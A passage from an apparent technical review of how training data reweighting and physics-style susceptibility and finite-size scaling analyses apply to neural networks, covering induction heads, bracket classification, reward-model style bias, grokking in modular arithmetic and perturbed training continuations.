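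They measured responses for enough text to fill about 4,000 training steps, which took roughly 500 times the compute of training the network once. They trained new networks for about 20,000 steps, cycling through this text repeatedly. Depending on the condition, they multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 on tokens with values below −2 on the second component, which were mostly continuations of repeated sequences. Tokens with positive values kept a weight of 1, and the weight changed gradually for values between −2 and 0. The text stayed the same, so networks in the zero-weight condition still processed repeated sequences but received little or no training signal for predicting them.

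Each condition had four networks with different seeds. With a weight of 0, induction heads hardly formed, and the heads' responses to induction patterns were about a tenth of their usual size. With weights of 2 and 4, induction heads appeared earlier and attended more strongly to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. Networks trained with equal weights usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while those with a weight of 4 often had three. The attention scores do not depend on posterior sampling, so a sampler error cannot explain these differences.

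The changes also had drawbacks. Wang and Murfet compared one network per condition, and the loss on ordinary text was lowest with equal weights and highest with a weight of 0. Suppressing induction also altered the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets.

The only comparison is with the equal-weight networks, which does not rule out that exposure alone explains the results. A network is unlikely to learn induction if continuations of repeated sequences have zero weight in its loss, and it should learn induction sooner if they have four times the usual weight. Predicting this does not require measuring a susceptibility. As described, the four conditions also differ in the total weight of the loss, which the theory holds fixed.

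Reweighting random tokens by the same amounts would control for the total amount of reweighting, and reweighting every repeated sequence by a simple counting rule would test whether the measured responses are needed. The most informative control would compare two sets of repeated sequences that are equally common and equally hard to predict, one with strongly negative values on the second component and the other with values near zero. If the component contains information beyond repetition, extra weight on the first set should make induction develop sooner than extra weight on the other.

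Even then, the result would show only that the measured direction matters to learning, not that the component is a distinct mechanism, because one set of tokens can train several mechanisms at once. The evidence that induction heads are a mechanism comes from studies of what the heads do.

### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also altered data by hand to change the spacing fin, the cluster of spacing tokens that Wang and colleagues had found in pictures of the response matrix. They shortened every run of spaces to a single space, or to a single line break where the run ended in line breaks, then trained one network on the result. When they measured its responses on ordinary text, the fin's tokens had spread out towards one end of the body and lost their orderly arrangement. This network had a slightly higher loss than the original on ordinary text but almost the same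 loss on the shortened text.

To grow a new fin, the researchers replaced half the closing curly brackets with runs of 1 to 50 brackets. The picture for the network trained on this text had a second fin, in which the brackets were ordered by how many others preceded them. Growing a fin is a more demanding test than removing one, because it requires predicting a particular new arrangement.

However, Wang and Murfet drew the new fin using text that contained the long bracket runs, while they drew the picture of the original network using ordinary text. The difference could therefore come partly from the tokens in the picture. Measuring the original network's responses to the same bracket runs would show how much of the fin depends on retraining. Neither experiment tests the inversion of the matrix, because they designed both data changes by looking at the pictures.

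### Choosing between two rules for brackets

In another experiment, Wang and Murfet tried to control which of two rules a network learned. The networks classified sequences of up to 40 brackets as correctly nested or not. As in earlier work by Li and colleagues, the training data left out every sequence with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but incorrect nesting, such as "))((". A network could then classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. Testing a network on the omitted sequences shows which rule it learned, because a network that checks nesting rejects them and one that only compares the counts accepts them.

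When two solutions have the same loss, the posterior favours the one with the lower learning coefficient. With 200,000 training examples, a difference of 0.1 in the coefficient gives odds of about 3.4 to 1 in favour of the lower one. Wang and Murfet therefore looked for examples that would raise one rule's coefficient more than the other's. They measured responses to 1,024 training examples in three networks that checked nesting and three that counted. Under simplifying assumptions, the least-squares solution gives each example a weight proportional to the difference between its responses in the two kinds of network.

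Some of the examples with the largest differences were "almost nested", meaning correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. Others were "almost equal", meaning the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and closing brackets outnumbered opening ones through much of the sequence. Wang and Murfet generated thousands of new examples of each kind, substituted them for ordinary incorrect examples, and trained 100 networks on each dataset.

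| Training data | Rule it should favour | Mean accuracy on omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | neither by design | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested examples | counting | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal examples | nesting | 0.497 |

Both changes moved the networks in the predicted direction. With more almost-nested examples, all 100 networks learned to count. The other shift is at least 2.7 times its standard error if the networks are independent, but they share ten seeds and ten data orders, so they are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker. Both datasets contain many repeated synthetic examples but moved the networks in opposite directions, so repetition alone cannot explain the result.

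The measured coefficients matched the predictions less well. Wang and Murfet re-estimated them on the altered data for 15 existing networks. As intended, almost-nested examples raised the coefficient for networks that checked nesting and hardly changed it for those that counted. Almost-equal examples should have raised it for networks that counted, but they lowered it for all networks, most of all for those that checked nesting. The difference in coefficient between the two rules still changed in the intended direction, though for a different reason than predicted.

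The examples themselves suggest a simple explanation. Both kinds miss an equal count by two, so they should be about equally hard for a network that counts. Almost-nested sequences break the nesting rule only at the end, but almost-equal ones usually break it for much of their length, so a network that checks nesting can easily reject them. A person might have used this reasoning to design similar datasets by hand. Comparing those with the datasets selected by measurement would show what the susceptibilities add.

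In theory, if a network fits all possible examples with zero loss, giving them different positive weights leaves its exact learning coefficient unchanged, but the estimate can still change because of the spring. With the sampler settings for this task, nβ = 100 and γ = 500, doubling a curvature of 1 raises the estimate from 0.083 to 0.143. Wang and Murfet may therefore have measured real changes in the width of the valleys, but such changes alter the posterior odds by a constant factor, not by a power of n.

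### Reducing a reward model's preference for style

*Patterning in Practice* applies the method to a reward model, a network that scores responses to guide the training of a chatbot. Reward models learn from pairs of responses in which one is marked as better, and they often learn to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers. The experiment used Gemma 2 9B Instruct, trained on 74,508 pairs from the public Skywork-Reward-Preference dataset.

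The benchmark RM-Bench measures this bias by rewriting each response in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. In its Easy comparisons the better response has the more elaborate style, in Normal ones the styles match, and in Hard ones the worse response is more elaborate. The observables were the losses on these three sets. The target was to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Normal and Hard, with the changes in the ratio 2 to −1 to −2. A more detailed version had separate targets for five subject areas, which gave 15 observables.

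Each training pair had a weight of 1 + α(χ†dμ), where α sets the strength of the change. With the simpler target, 5.3 per cent of the weights were negative. For these pairs, the researchers swapped the better and worse responses and used the absolute value of the weight. The accuracies below are percentages averaged over five seeds.

| Training weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
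|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three-loss target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen-loss target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

The simpler target reduced the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard from 45 to 17 points. A loss on Easy offset almost all of the gain on Hard, and accuracy on Normal fell slightly. The model therefore relied less on style but did not get better at judging content. The score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, fell by 1.4 points with the simpler target and 4.3 with the finer one. The researchers had consulted this benchmark when choosing their targets, so accuracy could fall further on new tasks.

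SteerRM, a method by Sun and colleagues that suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it, has raised scores on Hard by up to 13.2 points. SteerRM and patterning were tested on different models, so these results do not establish which method is better. Patterning takes much more compute, since measuring the responses took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors.

To test whether susceptibilities were necessary, a baseline weighted pairs only by the difference in length between their responses. In a single run it raised Hard by 30.0 points, lowered Easy by 41.3 and lowered RewardBench 2 by 9.4. This baseline was too strong for a fair comparison with patterning, which raised Hard by 12.2 points in the same run. If the baseline's effects are scaled down in proportion to match that gain, it loses about 17 points on Easy and 3.8 on RewardBench 2, compared with 13.6 and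 1.5 for patterning. This rough calculation suggests that a simple length rule reproduces much of the trade-off within RM-Bench but loses more accuracy on RewardBench 2. A run with a weaker length rule is needed to confirm this.

A side effect of the simpler target gives better evidence that the individual weights matter. Easy accuracy fell by 44.1 points on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where the right response is to help. The researchers suspected that the fall was linked to 2,112 training pairs in which a much longer answer was preferred to a short refusal. Patterning had reduced the average weight of these pairs to 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 and retraining reduced the fall to 13.3 points, while the gain on Hard stayed about the same.

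The observables were losses of the whole network, so these results don't show that patterning changed a particular internal mechanism. Weights calculated for the nine-billion-parameter model also raised Hard accuracy in two other Gemma 2 models, by 16.0 points in a smaller one and 13.6 in a larger one. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different design, the gain was 2.8 points with a standard error of 1.6. The weights therefore seem to reflect the data, and how models of one family learn from it, more than the internal organisation of a single network.

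### Small responses and large changes

The fluctuation-response identity gives the response to an infinitesimal change, but all these experiments made large changes. Almost-nested sequences make up about 0.5 per cent of random bracket sequences but more than a third of the incorrect examples in the altered dataset. For the reward model, the linear formula required lowering the Hard loss by about 2, although a model that scores both responses equally has a loss of only 0.69. *Patterning in Practice* uses the theory only for the direction of the change and treats the success of such large changes as an empirical finding.

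The response in the induction experiment was far from linear. Weights of 0, 2 and 4 differ from the normal weight by −1, 1 and 3, so a linear response to a weight of 4 would be three times the response to a weight of 2. A weight of 0 nearly eliminated the responses to induction patterns, while weights of 2 and 4 both left them only slightly above normal at the end of training. The second component's share of the variance, measured in one network per condition, was 0.98 per cent with a weight of 0, 2.96 with equal weights, 2.88 with a weight of 2 and 2.16 with a weight of 4.

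The clearest effect of the larger weights was that the circuit formed sooner. The equation dμ = χ dh does not predict this, because it describes averages around a finished network and has no time variable. The earlier formation shows that the reweighted tokens matter to learning, but it does not confirm the response predicted from the matrix.

Patterning also assumes that training tends to find the solutions that the posterior favours. The responses were measured near an old checkpoint, but the new network starts from random weights and may end up somewhere else. Wang and Murfet call the assumption a hypothesis and count their results as further evidence for it. This evidence is modest, because gradient descent could produce the same shifts simply by learning more from more heavily weighted examples.

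Cases where the measured responses contradict common sense would be a better test. The reward model's training data include 22,624 pairs in which the worse response came from a model without instruction training and is often visibly broken. A person would probably keep these pairs, but the finer target reduced their weight because they improved accuracy on Easy more than on Normal or Hard. Retraining with only these weights changed would show whether the measured responses can reveal something a person would miss.

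## Variation between training runs and tests of scaling with size

A response matrix describes the region of parameter space around one trained network. Some researchers also use the term "susceptibility" for the variance of an order parameter between runs with different seeds, which can be measured without a sampler or a perturbation. Researchers can also repeat this measurement on tasks of different sizes, which is necessary to test for a smooth crossover. Most of this work concerns grokking in modular arithmetic.

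### When a variance equals a response

If a field h adds a term −hS to the energy, the average of S changes with h at the rate β Var(S). This fluctuation-response identity holds for training runs only if the final networks are draws from an equilibrium distribution with a single inverse temperature β and the perturbation adds a term proportional to S to the energy.

Chen and colleagues chose S, the sum of the squared weights, with this in mind. Weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights during training, corresponds to adding a penalty of (λ/2)S to the loss, so lowering λ acts like a field that favours large S. They note that the correspondence is not exact, because their optimiser, AdamW, shrinks the weights in a separate step instead of adding the penalty to the loss.

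Because each run's seed also determines its training examples, the total variance is the average variance among runs that share a set of examples plus the variance of the averages across sets. Only the first part corresponds to a thermal response, and one run per set of examples is not enough to separate the two.

Bi and colleagues avoid this problem by giving all seeds in a condition the same examples. But they vary the share of data used for training, and this share does not add a term proportional to their order parameter to any energy. So even in equilibrium, their variance would not be the response to changes in this share.

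A direct check would be to change the weight decay slightly and compare the shift in the average of S with its variance between runs. Experiments that apply a short pulse of weight decay during grokking, described under control experiments below, are closer to this check.

### A peak from independent switching

Runs with different seeds do not influence one another, so a peak in the variance between them cannot come from correlations between runs. A calculation constructed here for illustration, and not taken from any of these studies, shows how easily a peak arises anyway. Suppose the order parameter has one value before some change and a value Δ higher afterwards. If a share p of the runs has switched, the variance between runs is

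p(1 − p)Δ².

If a measured quantity changes by Δ when a run switches, its variance across runs is 0.09Δ² when a tenth of the runs have switched, rises to a maximum of Δ²/4 when half have, and falls back to 0.09Δ² when nine tenths have. The peak appears even if every run switches independently and none is unusually responsive at that moment.

Differences in timing between runs also produce a peak in variance, as noted earlier. If all runs follow the same curve S(t) but start at different times, the variance at time t is approximately the squared slope of the curve multiplied by the variance of the starting times, so it is highest where S changes fastest. Researchers can calculate this prediction from the runs they already have, which makes it a useful baseline.

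The height of a peak is also uncertain. For a bell-shaped distribution, the standard error of a variance estimate is about 20 per cent from 50 runs and about 26 per cent from 30 runs. Picking the highest of several such estimates biases the estimated height upwards.

### Finite-size scaling

Physicists get further by comparing systems of different sizes. Near a continuous transition, spins are correlated over a length that grows as |T − T_c|^(−ν), where T_c is the critical temperature and ν is called a critical exponent. A system of side L counts as large or small only in comparison with this length. Dimensionless averages therefore depend on temperature and size only through the combination

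(T − T_c)L^(1/ν).

As L increases, the change must become sharper, with a width that shrinks as L^(−1/ν). The combination is zero at T_c for every L, so curves of a dimensionless average for different sizes must cross there. The peak of the susceptibility must grow as L^(γ/ν), where γ is a second exponent. These predictions fail, respectively, if the curves keep the same width, if they cross at scattered points, or if the peak stops growing.

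For the crossing test, physicists usually use the Binder cumulant,

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where m is the order parameter. In a large magnet above the critical temperature, m follows a bell curve around zero and U is 0. Below it, m is close to either of two opposite values and U is 2/3. *Data-enhanced self-learning projective quantum Monte Carlo with Rydberg-atom measurements* (2026) uses a rescaled version to locate a transition in simulated arrays of highly excited atoms. The curves for different array sizes cross near a common point, and after rescaling they collapse onto one curve.

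The same analysis works for some simple models of learning. In *Spectral phase transitions and trainability in neural network learning dynamics* (2026), the control parameter is the size of the training step, and the system size is the size of a weight matrix. The Binder curves again cross at a single point and collapse onto one curve after rescaling.

A collapse does not always identify the kind of transition. *Pruning-induced phases in fully-connected neural networks* (2026) uses the number of training examples as the size and fits the loss with two formulas. The first assumes that the correlation length diverges as a power law. The second assumes that it diverges faster, as in a Berezinskii–Kosterlitz–Thouless transition, a type known from two-dimensional systems. The power-law fits give large values of ν, which the paper takes as support for the second formula.

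### Modular addition at different sizes

Bi and colleagues applied these tests to grokking in modular addition. The system size L is the modulus, which is always prime, and the control parameter f is the share of the L² possible pairs used for training. They used the same two-layer transformer, with 128 numbers at each position, for every L, because changing its width or depth would change the kind of system as well as its size. They caution that this fixed network might become the limiting factor at much larger L.

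To obtain their order parameter, they record the network's activity just before the output layer on held-out examples and calculate its covariance matrix. Each of the 128 eigenvalues measures how much the activity varies along one direction. The order parameter, which they call the spectral head–tail contrast (HTC), is

m = ln[(sum of the five largest eigenvalues)/(sum of the other 123)].

The value is low when the activity varies in many directions and high when a few directions dominate, as happens when a network learns the regular wave-like representations that solve modular addition. Each run's value is an average over its last 1,000 training steps.

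For addition, the first sweep had 6,500 runs, covering 13 primes, 10 training fractions from 0.15 to 0.80 and 50 seeds per condition. A second sweep of 3,300 runs used six primes and 11 closely spaced fractions from 0.36 to 0.46.

| | First sweep | Finer sweep |
|---|---|---|
| Range of L | 53 to 251 | 149 to 397 |
| Training fraction where Binder curves cross | 0.390 | 0.418 |
| Spread of the crossings | 0.057 | 0.019 |
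| AIC difference in favour of a growing peak | 11.4 | 16.8 |
| Lowest Binder value, extrapolated to infinite L | 0.001 ± 0.157 | −0.67 ± 0.11 |

The change in HTC became steeper as L increased, and the crossings showed no significant drift with size. Bi and colleagues tested how the peak grows by fitting its height with a power law, aL^c, and with a curve that levels off, a(1 − e^(−bL)). The Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how well a formula fits, with a penalty for each adjustable parameter, but both formulas have two parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the fit. If each prime contributes one peak height, the AIC differences imply that the squared errors of the curve that levels off were about 2.4 times as large as those of the power law in the first sweep, and about 16 times as large in the second.

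Subtraction and multiplication gave similar results in the first sweep, with crossings at 0.465 and 0.431 and AIC differences of 9.2 and 8.7. Bi and colleagues conclude that grokking in this setting behaves like a transition rather than a smooth crossover. They leave open whether the transition is continuous or first-order.

### How far the growing peak can be trusted

The levelling curve was the only crossover model they tried, as they acknowledge. It is restrictive because it starts at zero and bends downwards everywhere, so doubling L can at most double its height. It would fit badly if the peak grew slowly at first, then quickly, and finally levelled off, although that is also a crossover. The largest prime is only 7.5 times the smallest, and only 2.7 times in the finer sweep, so a peak that levels off at L = 1,000 could look like a power law over this range.

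A more serious problem is that the order parameter, HTC, is the logarithm of a ratio and has no upper limit, so the distance Δ between its values before and after grokking can increase with L. The peak then increases as Δ² by the two-value formula, even if runs switch in the same way at every size. The table gives a constructed example in which the five leading directions account for 90 per cent of the variance before the switch.

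| Share of the five leading directions after the switch | HTC after the switch | Highest variance of HTC | Highest variance of the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 4.6 | 1.4 | 0.0020 |
| 99.9% | 6.9 | 5.5 | 0.0025 |
| 99.99% | 9.2 | 12.3 | 0.0025 |

The variance of HTC increases almost ninefold from the first row to the last, while the variance of the share increases by about a quarter. Bi and colleagues describe the curves for the largest primes as shifting upwards as well as steepening, so some widening of this kind is plausible. Dividing each variance by Δ² for that prime, or repeating the analysis with the share, would show how much of the growth remains.

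The theory also suggests that the scale of HTC is changing. For a magnet with N spins, the response per spin is βN times the variance of the magnetisation per spin, and that variance does not grow with size. In the standard two-dimensional model, it falls as L^(−1/4) at the critical temperature, but the susceptibility grows as L^(7/4) because there are L² spins. At a first-order transition, this variance levels off at Δ²/4. Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of seeds, which is always 50, not by system size. They argue that this factor cannot affect whether the peak grows, which is true because it is constant. Without a factor for size, however, neither kind of transition should make the variance of a bounded order parameter grow. Adding a factor of L would not fix the test, because even a constant variance would then appear to grow.

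The distributions of HTC across seeds count against the simplest version of this objection. If the runs had two sharply separated values, a histogram near the transition would have two peaks. Bi and colleagues examined the finer sweep with a smoothed histogram and a search for gaps, and found a single peak in every condition. This excludes two well-separated groups of similar size, but switching could still contribute. Two equally large groups with bell-shaped distributions merge into one peak if their centres are no more than two standard deviations apart, and the difference between the groups can then account for up to half of the total variance. The single peaks also don't resolve the problem of scale, since stretching HTC widens a single-peaked distribution too.

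### The crossings and the order of the transition

The crossings are stronger evidence than the growing peak, because multiplying HTC by a constant leaves U unchanged. They are still weaker evidence than in a magnet. HTC does not vary symmetrically around zero. If it has mean μ and a smaller standard deviation σ, then

U ≈ 2/3 − (4/3)(σ/μ)².

U is therefore close to 2/3 on both sides of the change and dips between them, where the runs differ most. If two dips have the same centre but one is narrow and deep and the other is wide and shallow, their curves cross once on each side. Sharpening alone is enough to produce crossings, so they are evidence only if they occur at the same location for all sizes.

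Bi and colleagues calculated this location from a dominant group of crossings and left out the others. An earlier summary of the first sweep for addition gave 0.411 instead of 0.390, so the choice of method can shift the estimate by about as much as the two sweeps differ. The finer sweep is more convincing because its fractions are only 0.01 apart and its crossings lie closer together.

A few unusual runs could produce the negative Binder values in the finer sweep, which would normally suggest a first-order transition, with some runs in one phase and some in the other. A bell curve cannot give a negative Binder value U, whatever its mean, but if 3 runs out of 50 have four times the HTC of the others, U is about −0.5. Three runs are too few to form a clear second peak, and the gap search required a balanced number of runs on each side. Bi and colleagues treated the order of the transition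 as unresolved if trimming extreme runs weakened the negative value and no second peak appeared.

They also tried to estimate critical exponents but decided not to rely on the results. Estimates of 1/ν ranged from 0.5 to 3.0 depending on which sizes they compared, and one data collapse fitted so well that they suspected overfitting.

It is also unclear whether the location of the crossing depends on the length of training. All runs had at most 40,000 steps of 512 examples. At f = 0.4 this is about 18,000 passes through the training data for L = 53, but only about 325 for L = 397. A run that would have grokked at step 50,000 is counted as not grokking, so the boundary near 0.418 might be the fraction at which runs typically grok within the limit. Such a boundary would be expected to move with L, so the absence of a significant drift is evidence against this explanation. Repeating a few conditions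 with a limit of 80,000 steps would be a better test.

### A renormalisation-group account

Chen and colleagues treat the training epoch, rather than the share of data, as the control parameter, so in their account the transition happens during a run. They use the renormalisation group, a physics method of repeatedly replacing neighbouring variables with averages and calculating how the interactions change. The rate at which small differences in the interactions grow at each step determines the critical exponents.

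Neurons in a layer have no positions, so Chen and colleagues first arrange their network's 500 hidden neurons in a line, keeping strongly coupled neurons close together. They measure the coupling between two neurons by the second derivative of the loss with respect to the neurons' squared weights. They then merge adjacent pairs into 250 blocks, and summarise the couplings before and after merging by the average strength between nearest neighbours and between next-nearest neighbours.

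They measured these numbers in 65 configurations (13 epochs and 5 strengths of weight decay) and fitted a linear map from the values before merging to the values after. The map multiplies differences by 1.57 in one direction and −1.62 in the other. The five critical exponents they calculated from these two factors differ by 1.2 to 9.7 per cent from direct estimates based on the training runs.

The agreement is less impressive than five separate matches would be, because two numbers determine all five exponents. Those numbers are also uncertain, because the fit gives most of its weight to configurations near epoch 145. By a standard formula, the 65 configurations count for about as much as 2.3 equally weighted ones, which is fewer than the three coefficients in each half of the map. The factor of −1.62 means that differences reverse direction at every step. Chen and colleagues attribute the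 reversal to their simplified map and use only the factor's absolute value.

The direct estimates also have problems. Three of them are power laws in the distance from epoch 145, where test accuracy rises fastest, and each covers only about a threefold range of distances. If epoch 145 is the critical point, the variance of the summed squared weights should be highest near it, but the variance peaks 27 epochs earlier, at epoch 118. Differences in timing between runs would explain this peak if the weights change fastest at epoch 118, which could be tested with the existing data.

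The constructed line is weaker evidence of spatial structure than it seems. One of the scaling relations that Chen and colleagues use assumes short-range interactions, but the average coupling between the closest 2.5 per cent of neuron pairs is only 2.1 times that between the most distant 2.5 per cent. They found no decline in coupling with distance when they placed the neurons in random order. But the method puts strongly coupled neurons together by design, so it would produce some decline even from random couplings. A fairer control would be to shuffle the couplings and then calculate a new order for the shuffled network.

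Chen and colleagues tested scaling with size in a further 350 confirmation runs, using seven different moduli. They recorded the epoch at which each run reached 50 per cent test accuracy and divided the standard deviation of these epochs by their mean. This relative spread shrank as the modulus grew, in proportion to L^(−1/ν) with ν = 1.40, compared with 1.44 from the renormalisation calculation. Rescaling the accuracy curves with the calculated exponent also made them overlap.

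These runs are the best evidence in the paper because they do not depend on the constructed line. But a larger modulus also means more training examples, and averaging over more examples can make runs more alike even without a critical point. If the timing depended on an average over L independent contributions, its relative spread would fall as L^(−0.5), and with L² contributions it would fall as L^(−1). The measured power, −0.71, lies between these two. Chen and colleagues also have to assume that the number of neurons and the modulus obey the same scaling law, because they merge neurons in one calculation and vary the modulus in the other.

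### First-order and glassy accounts

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) derives a transition theoretically in networks where both layers learn. Hong and Hong summarise it as a competition between two minima, one for memorisation and one for generalisation. As a control parameter changes, the generalisation minimum becomes more favourable and the order parameter jumps. Hong and Hong also report that the simulations showed mixed phases and hysteresis, meaning that the state depends on the direction from which one approaches the transition.

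This theory predicts more than a steep curve. Near the transition, runs should fall into two groups that become more distinct as the system grows. Bi and colleagues did not find two groups, but their networks are finite transformers, and the theory uses approximations suited to very large two-layer networks. A researcher could also test for hysteresis by taking a network that has already grokked, reducing the share of training data step by step, and checking whether it keeps generalising at fractions where a new network would fail to grok. Slow training alone could make the network keep its solution for a while, so evidence of hysteresis would require the difference from a new network to persist even when training at each fraction lasts much longer.

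Zhang and colleagues offer a competing explanation in *Is grokking a computational glass relaxation?* (2025). According to Bi and colleagues, the paper describes grokking as the slow relaxation of a glass rather than a phase transition. On this view, the network needs no critical share of data, only enough time to leave the state it reached while memorising. Bi and colleagues reply that shared crossings, sharpening with size and growing variance fit a transition more naturally than a general slowdown.

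Of these three observations, the growing variance is the weakest evidence, because the scale of HTC may explain it. Sharpening is also compatible with slow relaxation. Chen and colleagues found that the relative spread of grokking times shrinks as the modulus grows, so with a fixed limit on training, runs would change more abruptly from mostly failing to mostly succeeding as f increases. The shared crossing is harder to explain with the glass account, but longer runs are needed to rule out an effect of the training limit. The accounts may be compatible, since a system with two competing minima can also take a long time to move between them.

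### Correlated neurons and overlapping representations

A transition fails the first scaling test if it disappears in larger systems. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons*, trained small fully connected networks to recognise handwritten digits. They treated two neurons as linked if the correlation between their activities was above a threshold, usually 0.5. In small networks, the number of links multiplied within about ten training steps, peaked around step 37 and then fell. The largest connected group grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and a susceptibility based on the links jumped. Liu and Wang call this a second-order transition.

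Liu and Wang also report that the transition fades as networks get larger and eventually vanishes, which they attribute to interference among a limited number of neurons. By the usual standard, this suggests an effect of small size rather than a phase transition. The change is also visible in the loss, which falls quickly and smoothly until about step 100 and then slowly and unevenly. They plan to release their detailed methods only when the paper is formally published, so others cannot yet check how the result depends on the choice of threshold and network.

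In *High-Dimensional Latents Should Be Diagnosed Through Phase Structure*, Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026) propose a susceptibility for autoencoders, which compress an input into a list of numbers and then reconstruct it. They treat the compressed representation as a set of spins and calculate the overlap between two inputs, which is high when their representations point in similar directions. Their susceptibility is the variance of this overlap over pairs of inputs in one trained network, so they don't need to compare different seeds or apply a field to calculate it. They vary how strongly training confines the representations to a small region and look for a peak in the susceptibility.

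The argument that the peak marks a reorganisation is heuristic, and the two-value formula predicts a peak from clustering alone. In 128 dimensions, random directions give an overlap variance of about 0.008. Ten equally large, tight clusters at right angles to one another give 0.09, because a tenth of the pairs have an overlap of 1 and the rest have 0. If all representations merge into a single cluster, the variance drops to zero. Moderate confinement did make unusual images easier to detect. On Mars rover photographs, the standard score for separating them from ordinary images (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect separation) rose from about 0.66 to 0.76. This supports using the method to tune an autoencoder, but clusters that form gradually could produce the same improvement.

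## Disturbing a checkpoint and continuing training

Comparing seeds shows how much the outcome of training varies, but not when in a run the variation arises. To find out when, researchers can use the paired continuations mentioned earlier. They copy a checkpoint, slightly disturb one of the two copies, and train both on the same data. Because this method follows real training, it doesn't need a sampler or an assumption of equilibrium.

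### The paired design

These methods build on two earlier studies. In 2017 Achille and colleagues identified a critical period early in training when low-quality data could permanently damage a network. Networks recovered if the low-quality data came later. In 2020 Frankle and colleagues trained pairs of copies of a network on different random batches and found that copies made after an early unstable period ended in the same low-loss region.

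In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) disturb one copy once and keep everything else the same. If the arithmetic is reproducible, any later separation between the copies must come from the disturbance. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different order from run to run, which changes the last digits of a result, so Kwok and colleagues switched on deterministic computation and confirmed that two undisturbed copies remained identical. Liu and colleagues report this check only for a pilot experiment with a different optimiser.

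The check is necessary because very small differences can make two runs diverge. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed a single weight of an image classifier by the smallest amount that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. After three epochs, the changed and unchanged networks had accuracies of 41 and 31 per cent, although both finished at about 90 per cent. Over many such runs, the final accuracy varied about as much as it did when every initial weight was different.

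### Growth rates and saturation

If two copies start a distance d₀ apart and are d_K apart after K steps, the finite-time growth rate is

λ = (1/K) ln(d_K/d₀).

If the finite-time rate converges as the number of steps goes to infinity, its limit is the largest Lyapunov exponent, as *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) explains. A positive exponent is the usual sign of chaos. Training has a limited number of steps and a changing learning rate, so only the finite-time rate is available.

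Suppose the separation grows from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ in ten steps. The growth rate is 0.46 per step, or a factor of ten every five steps, so the separation would reach 1 after 25 steps. It cannot grow this fast for long. If separation is measured as the difference between the copies' updates relative to their length, two unrelated updates of equal length are only √2 (about 1.41) apart.

Starting from 10⁻⁶ instead would take 30 steps to reach 1, and starting from 10⁻⁴ would take 20. After 200 steps all three pairs would look the same because the response would have saturated. Its final size would show that the difference had time to finish growing, but not how fast it grew. To measure a linear response, researchers would have to stop much earlier.

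Saturation would explain why the separations that Liu and colleagues measured hardly depended on the size of the disturbance. Kwok and colleagues found the same pattern. They also found that the distance between weights did not grow exponentially over training, contrary to the simplest theory, but a short exponential phase could have been too brief to see on the scale of a whole run. *Leveraging chaotic transients in the training of artificial neural networks* (2025) reports an exponential phase of about 30 epochs in a small network trained on handwritten digits with a large learning rate.

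### Why optimiser memory matters

The optimiser AdamW keeps two running averages for every weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares. Apart from weight decay, each step is roughly −ηm/√v, where η is the learning rate. If two checkpoints have identical weights and m, but one has values of v four times as large, its next step is about half as long. The training state therefore includes m and v as well as the weights, and resuming from the weights alone would itself disturb training.

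Liu and colleagues disturbed the weights, m and v in turn at ten checkpoints. With disturbances of 10⁻⁵ relative to the size of each part, the average update distance after 200 steps was 0.505 for the weights, 0.507 for m and 0.529 for v. Saturation may explain some of this similarity.

Increasing the disturbance of v from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴ raised the average separation of the weights from 0.113 to 0.818. This may be an artefact, because Liu and colleagues scaled the noise to v as a whole, so it can exceed the smallest entries, and they set any negative results to zero. After an entry is set to zero, the next gradient restores it to only about a thousandth of its usual value, so the weight can take a step some 30 times as long as normal. Disturbing each entry in proportion to its own size would avoid the problem.

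### Changed predictions at a nearly constant loss

Liu and colleagues trained their small language model, with 76.8 million weights, on web text for 5,000 steps. They also continued training OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1.5 billion weights, for 2,000 steps. The study's 364 paired continuations come from only a few training runs, and many differ only in the size or location of the disturbance.

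In the small model, a weight disturbance of 10⁻⁵ led to an update distance of 0.960 when applied at step 2,000 and 0.039 when applied at step 4,000. These are the separations of 96 and 4 per cent mentioned earlier. For updates of equal length, a distance of 0.960 implies a correlation of about 0.54, which is too high to call the copies' steps nearly independent, as Liu and colleagues do. Giving the copies different batches produced a distance of 1.43, close to the value for unrelated updates.

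When training continued from step 2,000, the disturbance changed 35.7 per cent of the model's top predictions for the next token and 16.2 per cent of its benchmark answers. Only 0.8 per cent of generated texts stayed identical, because one changed token alters the context for all the tokens after it. The validation loss does not reveal this sensitivity, as it differed by less than 0.06 nats (units of loss based on natural logarithms) across all the disturbances of weights or optimiser memory. In a sample of 200 two-option questions about everyday physics, 28 answers changed while accuracy stayed at 56 per cent, so 14 answers became right and 14 became wrong.

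Near-ties help explain how this can happen. Suppose a model gives two words probabilities of 0.31 and 0.30, and a disturbance swaps them. The top prediction changes, but the loss rises by only 0.033 if the first word was correct and falls by the same amount if the second was. Over many tokens, these changes in loss largely cancel.

However, near-ties cannot be the whole explanation in the small model. The swap in the example gives a symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) of less than 0.001, but the measured average was 0.32. The copies had become noticeably different models of about equal quality, with gains on some tokens offsetting losses on others.

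Near-ties fit the results for OLMo-1B better. On average, 2.3 per cent of its top predictions changed after both 200 and 1,000 steps, and the divergence was about 0.0009. OLMo-1B's peak learning rate was also a fortieth of the small model's.

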